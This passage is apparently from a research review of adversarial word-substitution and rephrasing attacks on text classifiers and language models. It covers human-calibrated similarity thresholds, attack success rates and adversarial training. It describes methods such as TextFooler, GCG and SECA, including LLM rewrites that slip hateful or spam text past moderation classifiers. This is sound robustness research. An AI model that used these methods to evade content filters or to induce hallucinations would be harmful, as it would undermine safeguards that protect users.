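The third step took 5,000 ratings at six cents each, or $300 before fees. The researchers also added a grammar checker to reject any change that introduces an error, and called the new attack TFAdjusted.

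Before calibration, TextFooler's texts had an average rating of 3.28, close to "not sure". Texts from GeneticAttack, the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, averaged 2.70, on the "disagree" side of the scale. The next table gives TextFooler's ratings by dataset.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 |
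| MR (film reviews of about 20 words) | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The Yelp figure is below the researchers' own pass mark, although they write that raters on average agreed. The shortfall could be due to chance. If the average ratings of individual Yelp texts had a standard deviation of 0.6 (an assumed figure), the mean of 100 texts would have a standard error of 0.06, the same size as the shortfall. IMDB's 4.06 could also be above the pass mark by chance.

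The calibration improved word substitutions, as in one film review that credits a film with "some clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits", which is odd but intelligible. However, the calibration also reduced attack success by more than 70 percentage points.

The new limits also worked with a different search method. When Morris and colleagues combined them with GeneticAttack's search, the altered film reviews averaged 4.11. But both attacks swap words for neighbours in the same set of word vectors, so the result doesn't show that the limits would suit an attack that paraphrases whole sentences.

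### Similar wording and the same meaning

Earlier researchers had mostly asked people how similar two texts were, and Morris and colleagues argue that this question inflates the ratings. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if the one different word reverses the meaning. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable". A rater could fairly call the two versions very similar, but would find it harder to agree that the change preserves the meaning. Asking about similarity most favours attacks that swap single words, because they leave most of the text alone.

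Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made questionnaire with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", so a researcher could easily ask raters the wrong question.

The earlier ratings fit this argument. Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge whether each of TextFooler's altered texts was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, these answers averaged 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate 100 pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). They described the average of 2.23 as a small difference, although the scale's midpoint is 2.5.

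The table puts these ratings on a common scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). For example, a rating of 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5 becomes (3.37 − 1) / 4 = 0.59.

| Attack | Question about similarity | Question about preserved meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on MR | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| GeneticAttack | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The wording may not account for the whole gap, because the raters and the texts also differed. Jin and colleagues used film reviews altered to fool an older kind of network, whereas Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which takes more changes to fool. A clean test would involve asking comparable raters both questions about the same texts, and Morris and colleagues describe the effect without giving such figures. Still, a threshold calibrated on the similarity question would probably be much too loose, since a score of 0.91 would have meant that TextFooler's original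 limits needed no tightening.

### Telling altered texts from real ones

Morris and colleagues also tested whether altered texts raised suspicion. They mixed 100 short film reviews with TextFooler's versions of them, showed the texts to raters one at a time, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. Ten people judged each text.

| | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 814 | 186 |
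| Altered texts | 430 | 570 |

Raters were right in 1,384 of 2,000 judgements (69.2%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They called the altered texts altered only 57% of the time, and suspected the originals 18.6% of the time.

Later papers have mistaken the accuracy for the share of altered texts that raters caught. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, write that the judges correctly picked out 69.2% as suspicious. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), by the same three researchers, more explicitly describes the figure as the share of TextFooler's examples that people found suspicious. The mistake is understandable, since the original results table labels the accuracy "Non-suspicion %", but it overstates the share by 12 points.

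With TFAdjusted, the raters' accuracy fell to 58.8%, and with the genetic search under the same limits it fell to 56.9%. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers on original and altered texts. If raters still suspected 18.6% of the originals, an accuracy of 58.8% means that they caught about 36% of the altered texts (2 × 58.8 − 81.4). Calibrating on meaning therefore seems to have made the altered texts less suspicious as well, although the grammar checker may also have contributed.

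The researchers proposed counting a text as unsuspicious if the share of raters who call it altered stays below some limit, but they did not set that limit.

### Weaknesses of an average of 4

That rule for suspicion uses the share of raters, but the rule for meaning uses the mean rating, which can hide disagreement. Seven ratings of 5, one of 1 and two of 2 average exactly 4.0, so the text passes even though three of the ten raters deny that it preserves the meaning. Ten ratings of 4 give the same average. A rule requiring at least eight of ten raters to answer 4 or 5 would reject the first text and accept the second. For someone testing a classifier, the three low ratings are a good reason to doubt that the classifier made a mistake.

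Morris and colleagues also average the ratings a second time. They define the pass mark for a single text, but they chose the sentence threshold using the average over all the texts in a run. If half the texts each averaged 4.7 and the other half each averaged 3.4, the run would average 4.05 and pass, even though half its texts would fail. The share of individual texts that reached 4 would be more useful, but they do not report it.

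A related problem is that the average may not describe the texts nearest the threshold. In the word study, the pairs fell within a narrow band of similarity, so the average describes words at about that similarity. In the sentence study, the run at 0.98 contains every altered text that scored 0.98 or higher. Texts at 0.995 raise the average, and those at 0.981 probably fall below it. With a limit of 0.98, the accepted texts are therefore good enough on average, but the worst of them may not be.

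Agreement among the raters was modest. For each text, the researchers counted how many of the ten raters chose the most common of the five answers. The average was 5.09 for the original attacks and 5.6 for texts from the 0.98 run. Ten people answering at random would average about 3.8. The measure slightly understates agreement, because it treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers although both count in favour of the text. The researchers had no test questions with known answers to weed out careless raters, and they recommend adding them.

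Raters also had little chance to show that a limit was too strict. For example, TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable" in a review that called a film "a passable date film". Both words are faint praise, and many readers would accept the swap, but TFAdjusted found no permissible way to fool the classifier on this text. The procedure only checks whether people accept the texts that the program accepts, so the researchers would also need ratings of the rejected texts to find out how often the program rejects ones that people would accept.

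The sentence threshold of 0.98 holds only for the encoder in the study, a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity. Anyone who uses another encoder, such as TextFooler's Universal Sentence Encoder, has to repeat the third step. The 0.98 also depends on the word threshold of 0.9, because the researchers set that first and then tested sentence thresholds. A looser word threshold with a stricter sentence threshold might have received the same ratings.

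All the ratings come from English reviews, but Morris and colleagues also ran TFAdjusted on two entailment datasets, without asking people about the results. The limits may not suit entailment, because even mild swaps can change the correct label and the sentences are only about ten words long.

### Rating suspicion by degrees

Human ratings can be used to train a new score as well as to set a threshold for an existing one. Tonni and colleagues did this for suspicion. They argue that a yes-or-no question loses information, because a review with one misspelt word is much less suspicious than one that mentions "usa childish comedies" where the reviewer wrote "american teen comedies". Their raters used a scale from 1, very confident that a human wrote the text with no computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it.

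The dataset holds 3,015 short texts: 603 film reviews and four altered versions of each. One attack misspells words, and the other three, GeneticAttack, TextFooler and BAE, replace them. No rater saw two versions of the same review within a batch. The average suspicion score was 2.05 for the originals and 2.42 for the altered texts. The difference from the originals fell just short of statistical significance for GeneticAttack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24), while the misspellings (2.55) and BAE (2.68) were clearly more suspicious.

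These raters were much worse at spotting texts altered by TextFooler than those in the earlier study. They gave a 4 or 5 to 21% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. Counting every score above 1 as suspicion raises these figures to 65% and 61%, but the gap is still four points. In the study by Morris and colleagues, which used texts from the same collection of reviews, the gap was 38 points. The two studies used different scales, raters and mixtures of texts, and we can't tell from the figures which of these caused the difference. A suspicion limit set with one group of raters could be badly wrong for another.

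Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. Tonni and colleagues ran a smaller survey in which they told raters, truthfully, that most of the texts were computer-altered. The order of the attacks stayed the same, but raters found all the texts more suspicious. The human-written originals averaged 2.42, the same as altered texts had averaged without the warning. Ratings are therefore useful for comparing texts within a survey, but a fixed cut-off such as 2.5 does not mean the same thing from one survey to another.

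Three people rated each of 315 texts. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the ratings from the middle one. With three raters, this is a third of the gap between the highest and lowest rating, so it runs from 0 to 1.33. The result was 0.61, so the highest and lowest ratings were typically 1.8 points apart. All three raters agreed on only 43 texts.

Tonni and colleagues describe 0.61 as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the maximum. A comparison with chance is less flattering. If F(k) is the share of all ratings at or below k, three people who drew their answers at random from the overall distribution would have an expected disagreement of

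Σ F(k) · (1 − F(k)), for k from 1 to 4.

For these ratings the sum is about 0.70. The raters did better than that, but not by much.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the ratings. It averages the outputs of two models: a BERT model that reads the text and a second model that uses 322 numerical features. These features include the share of changed words, the results of two grammar checkers and a suspicion score from the language model GPT-4. On the 315 texts, the predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the median human rating, so they accounted for about 27% of the variation. The raters disagreed so much that no program could have predicted their ratings very accurately. The correlation was 0.50 for original texts, 0.37 for texts altered by TextFooler and 0.15 for those altered by BAE.

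Finally, the researchers added the program to TextFooler as a constraint, capping predicted suspicion at 2.5. Of 61 altered texts that had exceeded this limit, the attack found a less suspicious version for 42. They set aside cases where the predicted score was implausibly low compared with the original's, which left 23 pairs. Five people chose which text in each pair seemed to come from a human. The majority preferred the new version in 18 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). The average rating on the five-point scale fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

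In the clearest case, a reviewer wrote of "skirmishes for power waged among victims and predators". TextFooler's version began "the intermingled for power waged", and the constrained version began "the struggles for power realized with". All five raters preferred the constrained version. It reads better, but "realized with" is no closer in meaning to "waged among". The raters in this test never saw the original, so they could judge how suspicious each version looked but not whether it preserved the meaning.

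### Rating closeness to the original

In their second study, Tonni and colleagues showed raters both the original and the altered text, with the changed words in colour. Raters scored "adversarial closeness", which is how similar the altered text seems to the original, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). This is again a question about similarity, so it probably makes attacks that change few words look better than they are. Using only the TextFooler attack, the researchers collected ratings for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from the website Trustpilot, where the classifier under attack predicted the writer's gender, and for the 603 pairs of film reviews from the suspicion study.

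The averages were 2.82 for Trustpilot and 2.94 for film reviews, near the middle of the scale. Ratings of closeness and suspicion overlap but differ, with a correlation of 0.58 across the film reviews. When TextFooler changed "a markedly inactive film" to "a markedly idling film", the result received one rating of 4 for suspicion and one of 1 for closeness. The phrase looks odd on its own, but a reader who sees the original knows what it is supposed to mean.

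Raters disagreed about as much when they could see the original as they did when rating suspicion, with disagreement of 0.61 for film reviews and 0.62 for Trustpilot. By the formula above, random draws from the overall ratings would give about 0.77 for film reviews and 0.56 for Trustpilot. Raters therefore agreed more than chance would predict on film reviews, but there is no sign that they did on Trustpilot. Also, 1,500 of the 1,800 Trustpilot pairs had only one rater. Averages over hundreds of pairs can still be informative, but a single rating is weak evidence about its text.

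The researchers suspected that three kinds of change put readers off. Some changes replace a name, as when "the us and china" became "the us and porcelain". Others put a word into a form that doesn't fit the sentence, such as "technician salesperson" for "technical salesperson". A few bring in foreign words, as when "my next full years bill" became "my next holistic aged lois". (*Lois* is French for "laws".)

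| Kind of change | Trustpilot pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 100 | 3.12 |
| Word form | 598 | 2.84 |
| Foreign word | 22 | 2.78 |
| All pairs | 1,800 | 2.82 |

In a regression with all three kinds, only name changes had a statistically significant effect, raising the rating by about 0.32 points (p = 0.003). Together, the three kinds explained less than half a per cent of the variation in ratings (adjusted R² = 0.004). A name change makes a text look somewhat worse on average, but it explains little of the variation because only one pair in eighteen has one and ratings vary for many other reasons. Noise in the ratings also lowers R², regardless of what readers object to. The 22 foreign-word pairs are too few to show whether foreign words raise or lower the rating, since the estimate is compatible with an effect of half a point in one direction or a third of a point in the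 other.

Tonni and colleagues turned all three kinds into constraints. The new version of the attack rejects changes to the names of people, places and organisations, replacements in the wrong grammatical form, and words that a language detector doesn't recognise as English. These rules depend on the software that enforces them. In one case, the original attack had changed a customer's "cheers mike" to "cheers michaela". With the constraints on, the attack left the name unchanged but replaced "salesperson" with "marchand", French for "merchant".

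To evaluate the constraints, the researchers took the 449 Trustpilot texts with a rating of 4 or 5, ran the constrained attack on the originals, and had people rate the results. The rating improved in 247 cases. They then substituted these 247 versions, kept TextFooler's text for the rest, and reported that the average rating over all 1,800 pairs had fallen from 2.82 to 2.54.

The drop in the average is weak evidence, because a procedure that keeps only improvements can't make the average worse. The 247 improvements are also weak evidence. The researchers picked the texts for their bad ratings, and most of those ratings were one person's judgement. Some of the texts had been scored by a harsh rater and would have done better with another, even unchanged. If the ratings were random draws from the overall distribution, about 354 of the 449 texts would have improved on a second rating. Fewer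 would have improved if the ratings carry any information, but we can't tell how many fewer because the study has no control group. New raters could have provided that comparison by scoring the old and new versions of all 449 texts in random order.

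## How attack success changes when the limit changes

TextFooler lost most of its success when its limits were calibrated. Morris and colleagues ran the original attack and TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way under stricter limits, against versions of BERT trained on five datasets. Three of the datasets contain reviews, and the other two, SNLI and MNLI, contain sentence pairs for textual entailment.

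| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

On Yelp, TextFooler fooled the classifier on about 14 texts out of 15, and TFAdjusted on about one in 19.

Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attempts on the short film reviews in MR. TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. Most of the eight successes that TFAdjusted did not reproduce were bad texts. In one, "beautifully articulated portrayals" had become "terribly jointed portrayals", and in another, a story "powerful enough" to grip the audience had become "pompous enough". One or two were harder to judge, such as a review in which "scintillating" replaced "riveting".

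### Which limit matters most

TFAdjusted has a word threshold of 0.9, a sentence threshold of 0.98 and a grammar checker. The researchers removed these limits one at a time and ran the attack again.

| Limits in force | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
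| No word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives TFAdjusted's success on MNLI as 14.3% in this test and 14.8% in its main results.)

The word limit probably matters most because it controls how many replacements an attack can choose from. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered texts an attack can build as (T + 1)^W − 1, where each of W words has T possible replacements. Five replacements for each of ten words make about 60 million texts. If a stricter threshold leaves one replacement for each of three words, only seven texts remain, and the other limits can only reduce that number.

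Few of the attack's candidate replacements are synonyms, even before the limit is tightened. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had changed in news stories, found the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the counter-fitted vectors, and checked them against WordNet, a database of English word senses. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense that the sentence required. Another 1.6 were other forms of the same word, such as a plural or a different tense. The remaining 27 were mostly unrelated words. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word may fit a sentence without being a listed synonym, but a high threshold leaves the attack few words to try.

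The query counts support this explanation. TextFooler's word ranking takes about 20 queries for an MR review, one for each word. TFAdjusted averaged 27 queries per review, which left only about seven for testing altered versions. Under its own limits, TextFooler averaged 77 queries, which left about 57 for testing.

The removal test measures only what each limit adds to the other two. Before calibration, 28% of TextFooler's altered MR reviews contained new grammatical errors, which a grammar checker could reject. But the checker made little difference to TFAdjusted, presumably because the other limits had already excluded most of the word swaps that caused these errors.

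On IMDB, TFAdjusted without the word limit succeeded slightly more often (87.1%) than the original TextFooler (85.0%), even though it still used the sentence threshold of 0.98 and the grammar checker. On long reviews, then, a seemingly very strict sentence threshold did little by itself to reduce the attack's success. If TFAdjusted, like TextFooler, compared each version only with the one before it, that would help explain the result.

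### Better searches and looser limits

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as more successful than earlier attacks. But it differed from GeneticAttack in both how it searched and which changes to the text it accepted. For example, TextFooler allowed replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the limits, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits on 1,000 MR reviews.

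| Search method | TextFooler's limits | TFAdjusted's limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| GeneticAttack's | 95.0% | 12.0% |

TextFooler's search did no better under either set of limits than the genetic search, which breeds new texts from a population of altered ones. TextFooler's reported lead must therefore have come from its looser limits. It is less certain that the genetic search is better. Morris and colleagues' main results give TextFooler's success on MR as 86.6%, which differs by 4.5 points from the figure in this experiment for what seems to be the same attack. That difference is larger than either gap in the table. The genetic search also needed at least 40 times as many queries.

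Yoo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with more search methods and three sources of replacement words. Counter-fitted vectors with a minimum word similarity were the strictest source. The other two were WordNet and HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by smaller units of meaning. Each source had its own limits on similarity and part of speech. The table shows attack success against BERT on 500 MR reviews.

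| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's word ranking | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Beam search (keeps the best eight texts) | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% |
| Genetic search | 21.8% | 65.6% | 80.0% |
| Particle swarm search | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% |

With the strictest source, changing words in random order worked as well as following TextFooler's ranking. Three different thorough searches all reached 21.8%, although one used 175 queries per review and another more than 2,400. They had probably found nearly every successful text that the limits allowed, so a better search would have added little. With HowNet, however, the choice of search method changed the result by up to 34 points.

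On longer texts, attacks may be able to succeed more often than the highest measured rate. Under the strictest limits on Yelp reviews, the particle swarm search had a 47.2% success rate and the genetic search 37.6%, so at least one search missed adversarial texts that would have succeeded.

### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, developers add altered texts to a model's training data, with the original labels, to try to teach the model to resist the attack. But if an alteration has changed a text's meaning, the label may be wrong, and the model would then learn an error.

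Morris and colleagues attacked all 9,595 training reviews in MR. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT from five random starting points. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. TFAdjusted's texts may have done better because they were more accurate, but there were also far fewer of them, so they had less chance to do harm. Using a sample of 825 TextFooler texts would have made the comparison fairer.

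Training on either set did not make the model significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training improved robustness, while Alzantot and colleagues had found no improvement. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a good deal between starting points and between stages of training. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance.

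Later results were also mixed. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) added more than 100,000 TextFooler texts to the training data for AG News, a collection of short news stories sorted by topic. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp, the same method raised it from 90.5% to 95.1%.

A method that takes less computation worked on both datasets. Hauser and colleagues replaced important words with random neighbours during training, without running an attack, and attack success fell to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. This training ran for 12 passes through the data instead of two, which may account for part of the gain. Still, much of the protection seems to come from exposure to unusual words. TextFooler's replacements had appeared a median of 18 times in the AG News training data, compared with 736 times for the words they replaced.

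### Two explanations for the fall

One explanation is that BERT was robust all along, and that the high success rates came from texts whose meaning had changed. The other is that word substitution is a weak way to look for mistakes, so strict limits leave no substitutions to try, while other harmless rewordings could still fool the model. Morris and colleagues concluded that models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks", which leaves the second explanation open.

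Hauser and colleagues argue for the first. They tightened TextFooler's limits step by step and corrected the sentence check so that it compared each altered version with the original text. They tested 1,000 texts from each dataset; for Yelp, they used only reviews of fewer than 80 words.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Text used for comparison | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
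| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

In its initial form, TextFooler's sentence check lowered attack success by less than four points. Changing the check to compare against the original text, at the same threshold, lowered success by another 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. When the word threshold is loose, a properly applied sentence limit can therefore account for most of the reduction in success.

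Hauser and colleagues also asked people to rate individual substitutions, 100 from each of four attacks, shown within a short stretch of text. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. They counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it scored above 5. If a share p of substitutions does so and an attack makes i of them, they estimate the chance of a valid text as pⁱ. For TextFooler that gives 24% with one change, 6% with two and 1% with three. Averaged over the number of changes each attack makes, the estimated share of successes that were valid is about 4% for TextFooler and between 1% and 4% for the other attacks.

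This calculation assumes that good and bad substitutions are spread evenly over the texts. If each text had only good substitutions or only bad ones, the figure for TextFooler would be around 24% instead of 4%. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high, since readers become less forgiving as changes add up, but they did not ask anyone to judge whole texts.

The share of valid texts in an attack's output also understates how many inputs have a valid alteration, because an attack with loose limits stops once the label flips, even if a better text is available. For example, a rater who rejected TextFooler's "clever smithereens" would not have seen the "clever traits" that TFAdjusted found for the same review.

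Strict thresholds can also exclude good alterations. Hauser and colleagues criticise the calibrated values of 0.9 and 0.98 for excluding lower-scoring substitutions that people accept, so some of the fall in success may come from rejecting legitimate texts. Even so, success in their own experiment fell to about one in ten on both datasets with a word threshold of 0.8.

Chiang and Lee write that better attacks might show either that no real adversarial synonym substitutions exist, in which case the models are robust, or that they exist but nobody has found them yet. They also doubt the successes that remain under strict limits. A high word threshold favours other forms of the same word over true synonyms, and many of TFAdjusted's texts contained verbs in the wrong form. The grammar checker was supposed to reject these, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into correct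 news sentences, it reported only about one error per sentence.

Morris and colleagues' leading example involves a change of word form. TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. The new text is grammatical and few readers would take the review for praise, so the classifier made a real mistake.

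Attacks that rephrase whole sentences test the second explanation. If models resisted every harmless rewording, these attacks should fail under strict limits too. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* compares several attacks on language models that answer questions about a supplied document. An attack succeeds if the answer is no longer faithful to the document and the judging program rates the altered question as equivalent to the original. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three sets of questions.

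| Attack | Financial filings | General topics | Documents with false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (swaps in synonyms) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GCG (replaces single tokens) | 4.7% | 2.0% | 24.0% |
| SECA (rephrases the question) | 34.0% | 20.4% | 60.7% |

Small substitutions mostly failed, but rephrasing often worked. Versions of SECA also succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 24% of general questions and 70% of questions about documents with false facts. On the document questions, a model counts as having failed if it answers with the true fact instead of the one in the document.

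The comparison reflects both how each method searches and when it checks for equivalence. SECA checks throughout its search, while AutoDAN and GCG rely on cosine similarity until the final check. The judge is a language model and can be too lenient. In one published example, a question about the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils became a different question, about the biological classification of "an organism that spreads through physical contact".

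The evidence supports the claim that BERT resists most substitutions of close synonyms, at least those drawn from the usual word vectors. This claim is narrower than the title *BERT is Robust!* suggests, because it doesn't establish that BERT resists rephrasing. The results for newer models give some reason to doubt that it does, although answering questions is a different task from classifying reviews.

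### Thresholds set by a language model

Newer attacks often replace the sentence encoder with a language model that scores similarity. In *From Insight to Exploit*, the scores run from 1 to 10, and the attack has up to eight rounds to rewrite each text. Llama-3-70B gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, so the researchers set its threshold at 6. GPT-4o's scores were more stable, and the researchers set its threshold at 7 because the rewrites seemed better at that level.

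They then compared thresholds of 5 and 7, with the same model acting as attacker, scorer and target.

| Texts under attack | GPT-4o, 5 | GPT-4o, 7 | Llama-3-70B, 5 | Llama-3-70B, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| False political statements | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

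The researchers conclude that the attack works consistently across thresholds. However, success fell by 22 points for Llama-3-70B on spam. That model never gave a score of 5, so thresholds of 5 and 6 accept the same texts, and the whole drop comes from excluding texts that scored exactly 6.

For GPT-4o, most of the differences could be noise. Success on spam and offensive tweets rose slightly under the stricter threshold, which the researchers attribute to variation in the model's output. In their main results, also at a threshold of 7, success for GPT-4o was 75.0% on toxic comments and 65.5% on false statements, both about six points above the figures in the table. Two runs at the same threshold can therefore differ by more than some runs at different thresholds. Each dataset supplied only about 100 texts. The 11-point fall on false statements is the only GPT-4o difference that clearly exceeds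 this variation.

The two thresholds also cover only a small part of the scale. GPT-4o gave the rewrites average scores between 7.6 and 8.6, so a threshold of 9 would have excluded many of them unless the attack found closer versions. The researchers expected that a higher threshold would require more rounds and might lower success, but they give no results for thresholds above 7.

A high success rate at a threshold of 7 doesn't always mean the target classifier made mistakes. The attack sometimes prompted its rewriting model to remove offensive language while keeping the meaning. In one published example, a tweet that used a slur while rating someone from 1 to 10 became "this person is a 6". A classifier that labels the new version inoffensive is arguably correct. The researchers noticed this softening in both the hateful and the toxic texts. A threshold has to ensure that the rewritten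 text keeps whatever property the classifier is meant to detect, and a general similarity score may not do that.

### From a single rate to a curve

These experiments vary the threshold at a few points. Plotting success at every threshold gives a curve, which *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) does for attacks on models that describe images. If sᵢ is a similarity score between 0 and 1 for example i, and there are N examples, success at threshold τ is

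ASR(τ) = (100/N) · Σ 1{sᵢ > τ},

where 1{sᵢ > τ} is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. In that work the score measures how closely the model's description of the altered image matches its description of a target image, so the threshold defines the attacker's goal. The same formula works for a limit on altered text if sᵢ is the similarity between the original and the altered version, with a score of 0 when the attack fails.

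When success is expressed as a fraction, the area under this curve is the average score. An example with a score of 0.8 counts as a success at every threshold below 0.8, so it adds 0.8 to the total area before division by the number of examples. The BODEGA score from Przybyła and colleagues, which averages the quality of altered texts and counts failures as zero, is therefore the area under a curve of this kind. The curve also shows how the scores are distributed, which can't be recovered from the average.

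Changing the limit can even reverse which of two datasets looks more vulnerable, so success rates measured under only one limit can mislead. BERT looks more vulnerable on Yelp (93.2%) than on IMDB (85.0%) under TextFooler's limits, but less vulnerable on Yelp (5.3%) than on IMDB (13.9%) under TFAdjusted's. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, the success rates on AG News and Yelp differed by less than three points with no sentence limit, but with the corrected limit at 0.88, the rate on Yelp was twice that on AG News.

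A curve also lets readers use a different threshold from the researchers'. Someone who thinks 0.98 is too strict can look up the success rate at 0.95, provided the score comes from the same encoder.

There are two ways to plot attack success against the limit. The one that takes less computation is to run the attack once with a loose limit and then count how many of its texts pass each stricter threshold. That curve can never rise as the threshold gets stricter, but it underestimates what an attack could achieve under strict limits, because the single run did not have to find texts closer to the originals. The better way is to run the attack again at each threshold.

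*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* tests GCG at six cosine thresholds on two small language models. The table gives attack success before and after the judge checks that the questions are equivalent.

| Cosine threshold | Gemma 3 1B, before | Gemma 3 1B, after | Llama 3.2 1B, before | Llama 3.2 1B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
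| 0.80 | 100% | 14.3% | 100% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

After the check, success is highest at the 0.99 threshold for both models. A stricter search limit could plausibly raise success by steering the attack away from texts the judge would reject. But the percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, with at most three final successes at any threshold. Llama's two best results, 16.7% and 15.4%, would each correspond to two successes.

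## Surveys of how people read adversarial texts

Calibration uses human ratings to choose a limit before the attack runs. Researchers have also surveyed readers about the texts that finished attacks produce under the limits their designers set. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest of these surveys, testing nine attacks that replace words.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The researchers ran the attacks at their default settings against classifiers trained on three collections of reviews: IMDB, Yelp and MR. From 25,283 successful altered texts they picked about 3,000, none longer than 50 words. They recruited 378 adults, about half through LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant judged sentiment, clarity and suspicion for five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, then rated how well four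 more altered texts preserved the meaning of their originals.

Participants gave the altered texts their original label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for unaltered texts. They suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Their ratings of whether the altered texts preserved the original meaning averaged 2.11 on a scale where 1 is "No", 2 is "Somehow" and 4 is "Yes".

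| Attack | Source of new words | Kept the label | Suspected | Meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Counter-fitted vectors | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
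| PSO | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

(FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack, and IGA is another genetic search.)

The three criteria rank the attacks differently. BAE and CLARE were the worst at preserving label and meaning, but their texts aroused less suspicion than those of any other attack except FGA. Both use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. In "the food was ___", "awful" fits as naturally as "delicious", so the altered sentence can read naturally but mean the opposite. The Kuleshov attack kept the label almost as often as unaltered texts did, but its texts were among the more suspicious and lost much of their meaning. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's, although readers gave nearly half of BAE's texts the wrong label.

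Much of readers' suspicion seems to come from unclear writing. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", compared with 26% of those they found "very clear".

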